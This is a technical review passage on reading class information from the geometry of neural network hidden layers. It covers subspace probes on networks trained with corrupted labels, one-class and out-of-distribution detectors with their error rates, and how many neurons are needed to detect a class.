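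If h were (3, 3, 4), its projection onto A's plane would have length √18, or about 4.2, and its projection onto B's axis would still have length 4. The method would choose A because the projection onto its plane combines two components of h. On average, an r-dimensional subspace captures r/d of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector in a layer of d units, which here is two thirds for A and one third for B. The 99% rule can give classes different numbers of dimensions, so it favours those with more dimensions when a vector fits no class well.

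The number of dimensions also determines whether a class subspace is a small part of the layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy plot the number of components for each class and layer. For networks trained on correct labels, they describe it as significantly smaller than the number of units, but do not state a typical fraction. The fraction can also be small because a class has few images, since n images span at most n dimensions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so in a layer of 4,096 units a class subspace can have at most about 12% of the dimensions, however the network arranges the images. MNIST has about 6,000 images per digit and the network's layers have at most 2,048 units, so a small subspace there must have another cause, in the images or in the network.

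### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy used MASC to study networks that had memorised wrong labels. Before training, they replace each training image's label, with probability p (the *corruption degree*), with one drawn at random from all the classes. The random label can be the correct one, so with ten classes a corruption degree of 80% makes about 72% of the labels wrong. They then train the network until it reproduces at least 99% of the labels or has seen the training set 500 times. They don't use common techniques that limit memorisation, such as stopping early, so the networks score lower on new images than they normally would.

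MASC uses the same wrong training labels as the network. The test images have correct labels, so comparing the two on these images shows which better recovers the true classes.

The experiments use fully connected networks (MLPs) like the MNIST one, small convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same filters across the whole image, and two larger convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 200 classes. In the table below, the number before each arrow is the network's test accuracy in per cent, and the number after it is MASC's accuracy on the layer where it is most accurate. All numbers are averages over three runs.

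| Network and dataset | 20% corruption | 40% | 60% | 80% | Relative gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 87.4 → 96.9 | 73.3 → 96.5 | 54.2 → 94.8 | 32.1 → 83.4 | 160% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 → 53.4 | 40.4 → 50.2 | 30.6 → 44.9 | 19.7 → 32.4 | 65% |
| CNN, MNIST | 87.5 → 96.1 | 69.4 → 95.2 | 47.1 → 93.6 | 28.3 → 85.2 | 201% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7 → 83.6 | 61.4 → 81.9 | 43.3 → 80.0 | 25.6 → 73.9 | 189% |
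| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 60.5 → 61.9 | 46.2 → 49.0 | 31.0 → 39.3 | 18.3 → 29.3 | 60% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4 → 38.0 | 20.5 → 31.4 | 9.6 → 15.9 | 3.4 → 5.0 | 45% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 9.7 → 12.4 | 5.4 → 8.4 | 2.0 → 2.9 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 14% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 62.0 | 34.5 → 57.7 | 20.0 → 43.9 | 119% |

MASC beats the network in every case except ResNet-18 at 20% corruption, where it is 0.3 points behind. (For the MLP on MNIST at 80%, Ketha and Ramaswamy report the network's accuracy as 34% in the text but 32.1% in their table of averages.) The relative gains, which they quote most prominently, can make small differences look large. The 45% gain on CIFAR-100 is 1.5 percentage points. The 14% gain on Tiny ImageNet is 0.1 points, and there both MASC and the network are close to the 0.5% accuracy expected from guessing.

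Ketha and Ramaswamy also choose MASC's best layer by test accuracy. This gives MASC an advantage, because someone with only the corrupted labels would not know which layer to use. It is fairer to compare MASC with the network at its best point in training, which is also chosen by test accuracy. On MNIST at 80% corruption, the MLP's accuracy exceeded 90% early in training, above MASC's 83.4% at the end of training. But on CIFAR-100, MASC beat AlexNet's best accuracy when corruption was below 60%.

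### How subspaces fitted to wrong labels can work

At 80% corruption, about 28% of the images labelled 3 are really 3s, and each of the other nine digits makes up about 8%. The 3s are still the largest group. Let R_c be the average of hhᵀ over the true members of class c, and R̄ the average over all classes. If the classes are equally large, the images with label c have the average

R̃_c = (1 − p)R_c + pR̄

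The second term is the same for every label, so given enough images, a classifier that picked the label with the largest hᵀR̃_c h would make the same choices as one that used the correct labels. MASC instead gives equal weight to every component it keeps and drops the rest, but the calculation suggests why its subspaces still favour the true classes.

The calculation assumes that an image's activation vector doesn't depend on its assigned label. This is true of an untrained network but becomes less true as training goes on, because the network is trained to output "3" for an 8 mislabelled as a 3.

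We should therefore expect MASC to do fairly well even on untrained networks, and it does. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) compared the best layers of trained and untrained networks. The untrained networks did better for both MLPs at 80% corruption, and for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 60% and 80%. In most other cases, the trained network did better.

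Refitting the subspaces with the correct labels after the network has trained on corrupted ones gives stronger evidence that training has an effect. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that this raised MASC's accuracy at 80% corruption to 95.8% for the MLP on MNIST, and from 43.9% to 65.8% for ResNet-18. Every model had at least one layer where these subspaces did better than in an untrained network. Even an MLP trained on completely random labels, which performed at chance, had a layer where MASC reached 95% on MNIST, so memorising wrong labels had not destroyed the differences between the digits. But this version of MASC uses correct labels that weren't available to the network, so it can't show how much one could recover from the corrupted labels alone.

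In the reverse experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on correct labels, then scrambled the labels and fitted a subspace to each class as defined by the scrambled labels. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at 80% corruption, MASC matched the scrambled training labels almost five times as often as the network did. The network matched only about a fifth of them, so MASC must have matched nearly all. For the MLP on MNIST, MASC matched the scrambled labels only 3% more often than the network did, in relative terms.

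Simple geometry explains at least part of the AlexNet result. If a layer has more units than a group has images, the images can span a subspace that contains them all, whether or not they have anything in common. Cevikalp and colleagues note the same effect in older subspace classifiers, which can reach 100% accuracy on their training images in this situation. This effect isn't the whole explanation, because MASC also matched nearly all the scrambled labels for the MLP on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 images and each hidden layer has at most 2,048 units. Only performance on new images can show whether a group forms a meaningful class, because a subspace can fit its own training images closely even when they don't form one.

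### Other simple probes do about as well

Ketha and Ramaswamy compared MASC with five standard probes, using the same layers and the same wrong labels. The simplest, nearest class mean, averages each class's activation vectors and picks the class whose average makes the smallest angle with the new vector. The others were logistic regression, five nearest neighbours, and linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, both of which model each class as a normal distribution.

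The probes reached broadly similar accuracy, and none was consistently best. MASC beat nearest class mean and logistic regression on most layers of AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and of the MLP on MNIST at 20% and 40% corruption. Nearest class mean generally did better on the CNNs. It also takes less computation than MASC, which takes less than nearest neighbours and the two discriminant methods.

Nearest class mean uses one vector per class and ignores every direction in which the class varies. If it often does as well as a subspace that keeps 99% of the variance, then MASC's success at recovering the true classes does not depend on the extra dimensions. The results with smaller subspaces also suggest this, since on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST even a single component often beat the 99% version. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, however, the 99% subspaces did better than the smaller ones at 20% and 40% corruption.

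### From the probe back to the network

In their 2026 follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy repeated the measurements at many points during training. The network's accuracy and MASC's usually rose together over the first few passes through the data. The network's test accuracy then peaked and fell sharply as it memorised the wrong labels, while MASC's accuracy on the layers where it did best fell less and levelled off higher. This suggests that the same process may improve both at first, and that later training damages the network's answers more than the geometry of its hidden layers.

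ResNet-18 did not follow this pattern. MASC worked best on its early layers, which output 16,384 numbers per image. At the higher corruption degrees, even before any training, MASC on some of these layers was more accurate than the network ever became. MASC's accuracy on the earliest layer hardly changed during training. Much of ResNet-18's gain in the table therefore seems to come from class information that was readable before the network had learned anything.

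The follow-up also proves that MASC is not a linear probe. If p₁, …, p_r are perpendicular unit vectors that span a class's subspace, MASC picks the class with the largest value of

(h · p₁)² + … + (h · p_r)²

Because of the squares, h and −h always get the same prediction, and the boundary between two classes can be curved. In the three-unit example, the boundary between A and B is the cone h₁² + h₂² = h₃². A network's output layer computes only weighted sums of the activations, so MASC might be able to use information that the output layer can't.

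To test this, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear counterpart, the Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier (VeLPIC). It keeps only the first principal component of each class, and reverses that component if the class's vectors point the other way on average. It then picks the class whose component v gives the largest h · v. VeLPIC often beat MASC, especially at high corruption, so a linear rule could use much of the class information. MASC was clearly better on the early layers of ResNet-18.

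VeLPIC also beat logistic regression in most layers, although both are linear. Ketha and Ramaswamy speculate that logistic regression does worse because its training rewards reproducing the wrong labels, whereas VeLPIC summarises each labelled group without fitting individual labels. Their explanation agrees with the calculation above, in which averaging over many images cancels much of the effect of the scrambling.

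Because VeLPIC is linear, its vectors can go directly into the network. A classifier's output layer has one row of weights per class, and scores each class by multiplying its row with the last hidden layer's activation vector and adding a constant. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced each row with the VeLPIC vector for that class and set the constants to zero, so the network made the same predictions as VeLPIC on the last hidden layer. Late in training, this replacement substantially raised accuracy on new images in most cases, without any further training. In several networks, accuracy on the scrambled training labels settled near the share of those labels that were correct, which is consistent with the network having mostly stopped reproducing the wrong ones. The replacement often made ResNet-18 worse, especially at low corruption, because VeLPIC on its last hidden layer was no more accurate than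 the original network.

The edit shows more than a probe's score could. With different weights, the network's existing output layer could give better answers from the information already in the last hidden layer, and the scrambled training set was enough to find those weights. But the edit changes only the output layer, so it can't help when the most readable layer comes earlier.

The improvement also didn't always last. In single runs, Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit after 40 passes through the data and then trained for 60 more on the same wrong labels. Accuracy usually rose and then declined, though often not as far as without the edit. The CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST lost little accuracy at low and moderate corruption, while the MLP on CIFAR-10 at 80% corruption ended up worse than it would have without the edit. None of the experiments used transformers, the type of network behind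 current language models.

The 2025 paper had tried a less direct method, replacing the training labels with MASC's predictions and then training the network further. For the CNN on MNIST at 80% corruption, this corrected 72% of the wrong labels and made only 2.5% of the correct ones wrong, and the network's accuracy improved. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, MASC, like the network, had memorised the wrong labels, and the method corrected fewer than 0.5% of them at every corruption degree, even though MASC was more accurate than the network on test images.

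### No subspace decides alone

MASC's results show that information about the true classes can remain in the geometry of the hidden layers even when the network's outputs largely fail to reflect it. They don't show that any one subspace can be used alone to identify its class, because MASC always compares all of them. Fukui describes an optional rule in the classical method that rejects a vector if its best match falls below a preset threshold, but MASC has no such threshold.

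The experiments at 80% corruption show how much choosing the right class can differ from recognising a single class. The 99% subspace for the label 3 leaves out at most 1% of the total squared length of the vectors with that label. About 8% of those vectors come from mislabelled 8s. If all digits have activation vectors of similar length, the 8s would lose only about an eighth of their squared length on average even if they accounted for the entire missing 1%. This corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees from the subspace. For the real 3s, which make up 28% of the group, the same calculation gives at most about 11 degrees.

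To the extent that the mislabelled 8s resemble other 8s in that layer, the "3" subspace nearly contains the other 8s too. The same argument applies to every other digit, so a detector that used this subspace alone could easily accept all ten. MASC can still classify most images correctly, because an image's angle to the right subspace only has to be slightly smaller than its angles to the other nine.

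## Using one class subspace as a yes-or-no detector

No published study appears to have both used one class's part of a hidden layer as a yes-or-no classifier, without comparing it with the other classes' parts, and examined whether its success reflects the manifold and cluster assumptions.

*Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) examines similar geometry. It links images in a graph according to how strongly their activations seem to share a subspace, then draws the graph in two dimensions for six layers of one network. In deeper layers, images of the same class lie closer together and different classes separate. But the drawings don't measure a detector's error rates, and they include only images that the network classified correctly, which leaves out many of those most likely to lie between classes.

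### From a subspace to a yes or no

A detector needs a score that measures how badly a vector fits the class, and a threshold above which it rejects the vector. The score can be the angle between the vector and the class subspace. In the three-unit layer from the previous section, the nearest-subspace rule assigned h = (3, 0, 4) to class B, because h lies 36.9 degrees from B's axis and 53.1 degrees from A's plane, the plane of the first two axes. If each class has its own detector, both detectors reject h at a threshold of 30 degrees, only B's accepts it at 40 degrees, and both accept it at 55 degrees.

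Another possible score is the length of the remainder, ‖h − Ph‖, which is 4 for A and 3 for B. Unlike the angle, the remainder grows with the length of h, so a threshold on it tends to accept short vectors of any class.

Neither score depends on where in the subspace the projection falls. To include that, one can compare the coordinates Uᵀh with those of the class:

z(h) = (Uᵀh − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Uᵀh − μ)

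μ is the mean of the class's coordinates and Σ is their covariance matrix. z is a squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the class varies little. Suppose A's vectors have coordinates centred on (5, 5), with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The vector (5, 8, 0) lies exactly in A's plane, so its angle and remainder are zero. But its second coordinate is six standard deviations from the mean, so z is 36. If the class follows a normal distribution, 95% of its members have a z below 6.

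The opposite error is also possible. The vector (5, 5, 100) lies about 86 degrees from the plane, but its z is zero because z doesn't measure anything outside the subspace. The distance within the subspace and the distance from it therefore detect different kinds of poor fit.

Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, write that a detector needs features that are compact, meaning that images of the class lie close together, and descriptive, meaning that images of different classes lie apart. They note that PCA features are descriptive but not necessarily compact. A class can spread widely within its own subspace, leaving plenty of room for other images to fall there too.

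To set a threshold from the 3s alone, one can measure the score on 1,000 held-out 3s and choose the value that 950 of them fall below. The detector should then accept about 95% of new 3s. This controls only how often it wrongly rejects a 3. How often it wrongly accepts other images depends on their scores, which can't be determined from the 3s alone.

The angle has another weakness in layers whose units never output negative numbers, because all the activation vectors point into the same corner of the space. Suppose a single direction accounts for 80% of the squared length of every vector, and every class subspace contains that direction. Then cos²θ is at least 0.8 for every image and every class, so no angle can exceed 26.6 degrees and a threshold of 30 degrees accepts every image. Subtracting the average over all classes would remove much of this shared component, but the detector would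 then use data from the other classes.

### Error rates when the class is rare

Suppose a collection of 100,000 images contains 1,000 equally common classes. A detector for one class accepts 95% of its 100 images and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 99,900. It therefore accepts 95 images correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 8.7% of the images it accepts belong to the class. With ten equally common classes, as in MNIST, and the same error rates, about 91% would belong to the class. To reach 90% with 1,000 classes, the detector could wrongly accept only about 0.01% of the other images.

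The share of alarms that are right is the detector's *precision*, and the share of its class that it catches is its *recall*. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides the problem. This detector makes 1,004 errors in 100,000 images, for an accuracy of 99.0%, but a detector that always answers no makes only 100 errors, for an accuracy of 99.9%.

With 1,000 such detectors, about ten detectors for wrong classes would accept each image. The nearest-subspace rule could still choose the right class, because it picks only the class with the best score.

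Many researchers summarise a score without choosing a threshold by using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random member of the class fits better than a random non-member. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC does not depend on how common the class is, which makes it convenient for comparing scores but can make a detector look better than it is in use. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the detector with 8.7% precision has an AUROC above 99.7%.

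*Average precision* averages the precision over the possible thresholds. It depends on how common the class is, so a value measured on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how well the detector works when the class is rare.

A false acceptance rate averaged over the other classes can also mislead. An average of 1% over 999 classes could mean that the detector accepts every image from ten similar classes and none from the rest. To judge a class detector, we would want its recall on held-out images, its false acceptance rate for each other class, and its precision on a realistic mix of classes. We should fix the threshold before looking at the test images.

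### Classes that the detector has never seen

A designer who has examples of the other digits can measure how many of them the detector accepts, and lower the threshold if there are too many. This isn't possible for classes the designer didn't anticipate. Perera and colleagues describe a one-class detector as drawing a boundary around the known class in the hope of separating it from everything else. They treat one-class detection as the extreme case of *open-set recognition*, in which a classifier assigns an input to one of several known classes or to none of them.

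Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, tested a drone detector on classes it had not seen in training. They froze networks already trained on ImageNet and trained a small classifier on top that favours boundaries enclosing the drones. Unlike a strict one-class detector, it also learned from negative examples of other flying objects (birds, bald eagles and airliners). The tests added vultures, airships, jeeps and cranes (the machines), along with low-resolution pictures of airplanes, birds and trucks. They measured average precision over three runs.

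All three networks did much better than chance on every class, but their results were generally better and varied less between runs on classes seen in training. Performance fell most clearly on cranes and jeeps, even though a jeep looks less like a drone than an airliner does. The detector may have learned what distinguishes drones from other flying objects, which would not necessarily help with jeeps. Lau and colleagues suggest that it may not have learned the characteristics of drones well.

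Only the small classifier on top had not been trained on jeeps. Jeeps and cranes are ImageNet classes, so the frozen networks had already learned to recognise them, but the detector still had trouble with them. This experiment did not use class subspaces, but it shows that good results against known negatives do not establish that a detector will reject others.

### Earlier scores for unfamiliar images

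Most work on rejecting unseen classes is on *out-of-distribution detection*, which means deciding whether an image belongs to any of the classes a classifier was trained on. This is a broader task than deciding whether an image is a 3. The usual methods leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a score from its activations or outputs.

In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, now often called MDS. It models each class's activation vectors as a normal distribution with its own mean μ_c, but uses one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

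min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A shared covariance matrix is practical because a layer can have more units than a class has images, in which case the class's own covariance matrix has no inverse. But sharing the matrix assumes that activations for different classes, such as goldfish and fire engines, vary in the same directions.

ViM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits a single subspace to the activations of all the classes and measures the length of the part of h that falls outside it. It scales this length, uses it as the output score of an extra "none of these" class, and compares it with the network's scores for the real classes. If an unfamiliar image's activation lies inside the shared subspace, little remains outside it for ViM to detect.

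Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compare these methods with newer ones on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The classifiers are trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the unfamiliar images come in two groups. *Near* images resemble the known classes, as an unlisted breed of dog would. *Far* images, such as close-up photographs of textures, differ more. The table gives AUROC in per cent for three networks, with near images before the slash and far images after it. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the other two are transformers.

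| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's highest class probability | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| MDS | 79.0 / 92.7 | 55.4 / 74.1 | 75.2 / 91.5 |
| ViM | 77.0 / 92.9 | 72.0 / 92.6 | 75.3 / 93.3 |
| MDS++ | 79.9 / 93.3 | 74.7 / 95.1 | 78.9 / 93.7 |
| MDS++ with Shin and Kim's signal | 81.1 / 92.3 | 78.2 / 95.5 | 80.9 / 93.0 |

On ResNet-50, MDS is barely better than guessing for near images, with an AUROC of 55.4%. MDS++, a 2025 variant, raises this to 74.7% by first scaling every activation vector to the same length. Differences in length had apparently obscured differences in direction. The angle between a vector and a subspace doesn't depend on the vector's length, so it avoids this problem.

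ViM rejects far images well on all three networks, but on ResNet-50 and Swin-T it handles near images worse than the network's highest class probability does. We would expect this if near images mostly stay inside the subspace that the known classes share.

### Sixteen directions for each class

Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, gives each class its own small subspace of the last hidden layer, after scaling every activation vector to length one. The subspace's directions come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary has 6,144 directions, each with its own neuron, and only the 32 most active neurons can contribute for any one image. These neurons belong to the autoencoder, so selecting some of them does not select units of the classifier's hidden layer.

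On ViT-B/16, two images of the same class activated mostly different neurons. Their average overlap, measured as the number of neurons active for both divided by the number active for either, was only about 0.09. If each image activates 32 neurons, two images share about five. Two random sets of 32 would share only 0.17 neurons on average, so the overlap is far from accidental. But some neurons may be active for images of many classes, so the shared neurons may not be specific to the class.

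A class is hard to describe by its active neurons because they change with every image. PLUS therefore uses a fixed set for each class, the 16 neurons with the highest average activation over that class's training images. It then replaces their 16 directions with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace. This subspace has between 0.8% and 3.1% of the layer's dimensions, depending on the network.

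Next, PLUS estimates the mean and covariance of the class's coordinates from at most 300 images. A covariance matrix for 16 coordinates has 136 distinct entries, whereas one for all 2,048 units of ResNet-50's last hidden layer would have about 2.1 million. PLUS can therefore estimate a separate matrix for every class, unlike MDS.

For a new image, the classifier first predicts a class. PLUS projects the activation vector onto that class's subspace and computes z, the distance within the subspace defined earlier, after subtracting a constant vector that the autoencoder has learned. It then adds z to the score of an existing detector A:

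S = c_A + 0.5 c_z

The two terms are A's score and z, each shifted and scaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one on familiar images that the network classified correctly. Shin and Kim set the weight to 0.5 in advance and used it for every detector and network.

Adding z to 18 existing detectors on seven networks raised the AUROC for near images in all 126 combinations. For far images, it raised the AUROC in 321 of 378 comparisons (18 detectors, seven networks and three sets of images) and never lowered it by more than about 1.8 points.

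Weak detectors gained the most. On ViT-B/16, GradNorm gained 20.1 points from a starting score of 39.3%, which is worse than guessing. MDS++ gained between 1.2 and 3.5 points on the three networks in the table. On ResNet-50, the combined score was 78.23%, almost the same as the best existing detector's 78.17%.

Combining any two detectors might help, so Shin and Kim also tried adding existing detectors in place of z. On every network, adding z improved near detection more than adding another detector did on average. They then added z to 714 pairs of existing detectors, and it helped every time. So z contains information that those detectors do not.

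Their tests with other subspaces are more informative about class subspaces. With MDS++ as the other detector, they replaced the 16 directions with random directions, 16 random neurons of the autoencoder, or the leading PCA directions of each class. The figures are AUROC percentages for near images.

| Subspace used for z | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MDS++ alone) | 79.9 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
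| 16 random directions | 79.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| 16 random autoencoder neurons | 79.3 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| The class's 16 most active neurons | 81.2 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| PCA of the class | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.4 |

Random directions did not help, so the improvement depends on choosing directions that suit the class. Using an autoencoder to choose them matters less. Ordinary PCA did slightly better than the autoencoder on the two transformers and worse on ResNet-50. The autoencoder's advantage is that it is more consistent. Across all seven networks, its directions were at most 0.93 points behind the best choice, compared with 1.91 for PCA.

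The covariance matrix also has to be specific to the class. When Shin and Kim kept the 16 chosen directions but used a single covariance matrix for all the classes, ResNet-50's result fell from 78.2% to 74.8%, almost the same as without z. So part of the useful information is in how each class varies within its subspace, which an angle to the subspace would not measure.

Sixteen dimensions are also not always necessary. With far fewer, the transformers lost little of the improvement for near images. But on ResNet-50, cutting to two dimensions made 11 of the 18 combined detectors worse at rejecting far images than the original detectors. The results show no sign that class subspaces have a natural size that holds across networks.

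### Why the score is a supplement

Shin and Kim argue that far images mostly fail to activate the directions of their predicted class, so many existing scores can detect them. In their account, near images activate those directions much as familiar images do, but in slightly unusual combinations. A distance within the subspace can detect these combinations, but it does poorly on some kinds of far image.

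On the two transformers, z alone detected texture photographs less well than ViM, with an AUROC of about 74 to 78% compared with 91 to 93%. Shin and Kim explain that these photographs contain no objects or scenes and deviate little within the predicted class's subspace. Giving z more weight makes the detection of textures worse, and on most of the networks a weight above 0.5 brought little further improvement for near images. Shin and Kim therefore present z as an addition to other detectors, not a replacement.

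Even the combined scores make many errors. A common measure, FPR95, is the share of one group that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the other group. Shin and Kim treat unfamiliar images as the group to catch. With MDS++ and z on ViT-B/16, a threshold that catches 95% of the near images also rejects 64% of the familiar ones. No combination on the three main networks brought this rate below 60%.

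The result is worse when unfamiliar images are rare, as it was for a single class. If 10 of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar near images, this detector would catch nine or ten of them but also reject about 630 familiar images, so only about 1.5% of its rejections would be right.

### How much each score relies on the other classes

None of these experiments isolates a single class completely. The next table shows where other classes affect each score, apart from their role in training the network.

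| Score | Fitted to one class | Depends on other classes through |
|---|---|---|
| Angle to the 3s' subspace | Subspace and threshold | Nothing further |
| MDS | Mean | Shared covariance and choice of the nearest class |
| ViM | Nothing | Common subspace and the network's output scores |
| z | Choice of 16 neurons, mean and covariance | Autoencoder, predicted class and scaling of the score |

The detector also depends on the data used to train the network. Perera and colleagues observe that the usual ways of learning deep features need several classes and so fit poorly with one-class classification. A network trained on all ten digits has learned to distinguish 3s from 8s, and a subspace fitted only to its activations for 3s still benefits from that. Only the last step, fitting the subspace, uses a single class. This doesn't matter if the aim is to reuse part of a trained classifier, but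 it would be misleading to say that the detector was built from 3s alone.

In PLUS, the most important outside help is the predicted class. The classifier rules out the other 999 classes before z is used, and the benchmark tests only whether the image belongs to any known class. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky, accepting the image still counts as correct because wolves are a known class, even though a husky detector should reject it.

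Testing z as a husky detector would mean computing it in the husky subspace for every image, whatever the classifier predicts. This may work because the subspace uses the neurons most active for huskies, so images that do not activate them should fall far from the husky mean. Fire engines would probably be easy to reject. Wolves may activate many of the same neurons, and the results for near images suggest that the distance within the subspace would reject only some of them. With 1,000 equally common classes, wrongly accepting a tenth of the images from ten classes like wolves would produce about as many false alarms as correct detections.

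## Detecting a class from a few neurons or an extracted subnetwork

The directions that PCA finds for a class usually involve every neuron in a layer. A detector that uses only a few neurons would be simpler, and it might show which parts of the network handle the class. In the extreme case, each class would have its own neuron. Neuroscientists call a brain cell like this a *grandmother cell*, after the conjecture that some cells respond only to something as specific as one's grandmother's face.

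### How many neurons a class needs

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, 2014) looked for grandmother cells in a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. By their definition, a grandmother cell for cats fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else, so its output alone would have a high average precision as a cat detector. They tested the network on photographs from PASCAL, which has labels for 20 kinds of object, and cropped each photograph to the labelled object.

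The network's fifth layer has 256 filters, each of which responds to one visual pattern and is applied at 36 positions in the image. Agrawal and colleagues kept only each filter's strongest response, which gives 256 numbers per image. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that behaved like a grandmother cell, a unit that responds selectively to one class.

They then counted how many filters it takes to detect each class. For each class, they trained a linear one-versus-rest classifier on all 256 numbers and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. They retrained the classifier on the top one, two, three, five and so on, until it reached 50% and then 90% of the full layer's average precision. They did the same for the 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer. They repeated both counts after *fine-tuning* the network, which means continuing its training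 on a new task, here the 20 PASCAL classes.

| Layer | Training | Classes where one neuron gives 50% | Neurons for 90%, median | Neurons for 90%, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | ImageNet only | 1 of 20 | 40 | 15–100 |
| Fifth | Fine-tuned | 2 of 20 | 35 | 10–80 |
| Last hidden | ImageNet only | 7 of 20 | 36 | 8–40 |
| Last hidden | Fine-tuned | 18 of 20 | 7.5 | 2–40 |

After fine-tuning, a single neuron in the last hidden layer achieved at least half of the full layer's performance on 18 of the 20 PASCAL classes. But half is easy to reach, especially for common classes. People make up more than a third of the labelled objects, so even random scores give an average precision of more than a third for that class, which may not be far below half of the full layer's. Reaching 90% of the full layer's performance usually took several neurons, and dozens for some classes.

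The table also suggests that the number of neurons needed to detect a class depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. The ImageNet network was not trained on PASCAL's 20 classes, and in its last hidden layer a typical class needed 36 neurons for 90%. Fine-tuning cut that to seven or eight. These counts could overstate the minimum number needed, because the top-ranked neurons of a large classifier aren't necessarily the best small set.

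Agrawal and colleagues also took the 50 most useful fifth-layer filters for each class and compared these sets between pairs of classes. They found little overlap, though related classes shared more. Two random sets of 50 would have about ten filters in common.

In another experiment, they replaced every positive activation with 1 and left the zeros alone, which preserves only which neurons are active. For a linear classifier on the last hidden layer, mean average precision on whole PASCAL images fell only from 74.1% to 73.7%. On the fifth layer, it fell further, from 65.6% to 60.8%. The pattern of active neurons late in the network therefore carries nearly all the class information that a linear classifier can use.

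### When one neuron is enough

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when neurons can separate a class by being on or off. Their theorems are about the neurons of a sparse autoencoder, but the geometry is the same for ordinary hidden neurons like those in the MNIST network. Such a neuron is on wherever

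w · x + b > 0

Here x is the neuron's input vector, w holds its weights and b is the constant it adds. The points satisfying this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

The theorems use the *convex hull* of a set of points, the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Let C be the points of the class and D all the other points in the data. One neuron can be on for all of C and off for all of D if and only if the convex hull of C does not meet the convex hull of D. (For infinite sets, D's hull has to include its edge.)

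Several neurons can detect classes that a single neuron cannot. Suppose the detector gives a positive result only if all of them are on. Each neuron can then exclude a different part of D, so the convex hull of D may overlap C. The convex hull of C must still contain no points or limit points of D.

If a cluster of 3s sits in the middle of a sheet of paper, with clusters of other digits in the four corners, a rubber band stretched around the corner clusters also encloses the 3s, so no single neuron can separate the 3s from the other digits. Four neurons can, if each cuts off one corner. If the 3s instead form a ring with the 8s inside it, a rubber band around the 3s also encloses the 8s, so no number of neurons can detect the 3s by all being on at once.

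Fitting a subspace with PCA could not tell apart the two circles in the earlier example, where class A has radius 1 and class B has radius 2, but four neurons can detect class A. If one neuron is on where x < 1.2 and the others are on where x > −1.2, y < 1.2 and y > −1.2 respectively, all four are on only inside a square that contains the small circle and lies inside the large one. The same kind of detector can't pick out class B, because B surrounds A. A later layer could detect B by checking whether any of the four neurons is off, but that is not the theorem's rule.

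With a finite sample, the condition can hold even for arbitrary labels. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 points in general position into any two groups. A neuron with 4,096 inputs could therefore separate 50 arbitrary images from 4,000 others. As with subspaces that fit their own training images, only tests on new images can show whether the separation is meaningful.

The theorems also assume that the weights can be chosen freely, so they establish which detectors could exist, not which ones training produces. Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders and measured how well their neurons detect known classes. They used the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. For a surrounded cluster in artificial two-dimensional data, the best single neuron scored 0.405 and seven neurons together scored 0.887. For a cluster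 at the edge, one neuron could score 1, but some autoencoders had no well-placed neuron for it. In one of them, using three neurons raised the score from 0.475 to 0.996. A class may therefore need several neurons because of its shape or because training didn't produce a single well-placed one.

They also tested ten classes of photographs, using vectors of 768 numbers from an existing image network. For the tench, a fish, using five neurons raised the F1 score from 0.446 to 0.768. More neurons are not always better, since each one can exclude some members of the class along with the non-members. In the ordinary autoencoders, 13 of the 15 classes of images and review sentences scored best with several neurons.

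However, 12 of the 15 had their best score overall with a single neuron from another kind of autoencoder, in which only the k most active neurons can be on, like the one Shin and Kim used. A neuron in this kind of autoencoder turns off when k others are more active, so whether it is on depends on the weights of many other neurons, and the region where it is on can have many sides and need not be convex.

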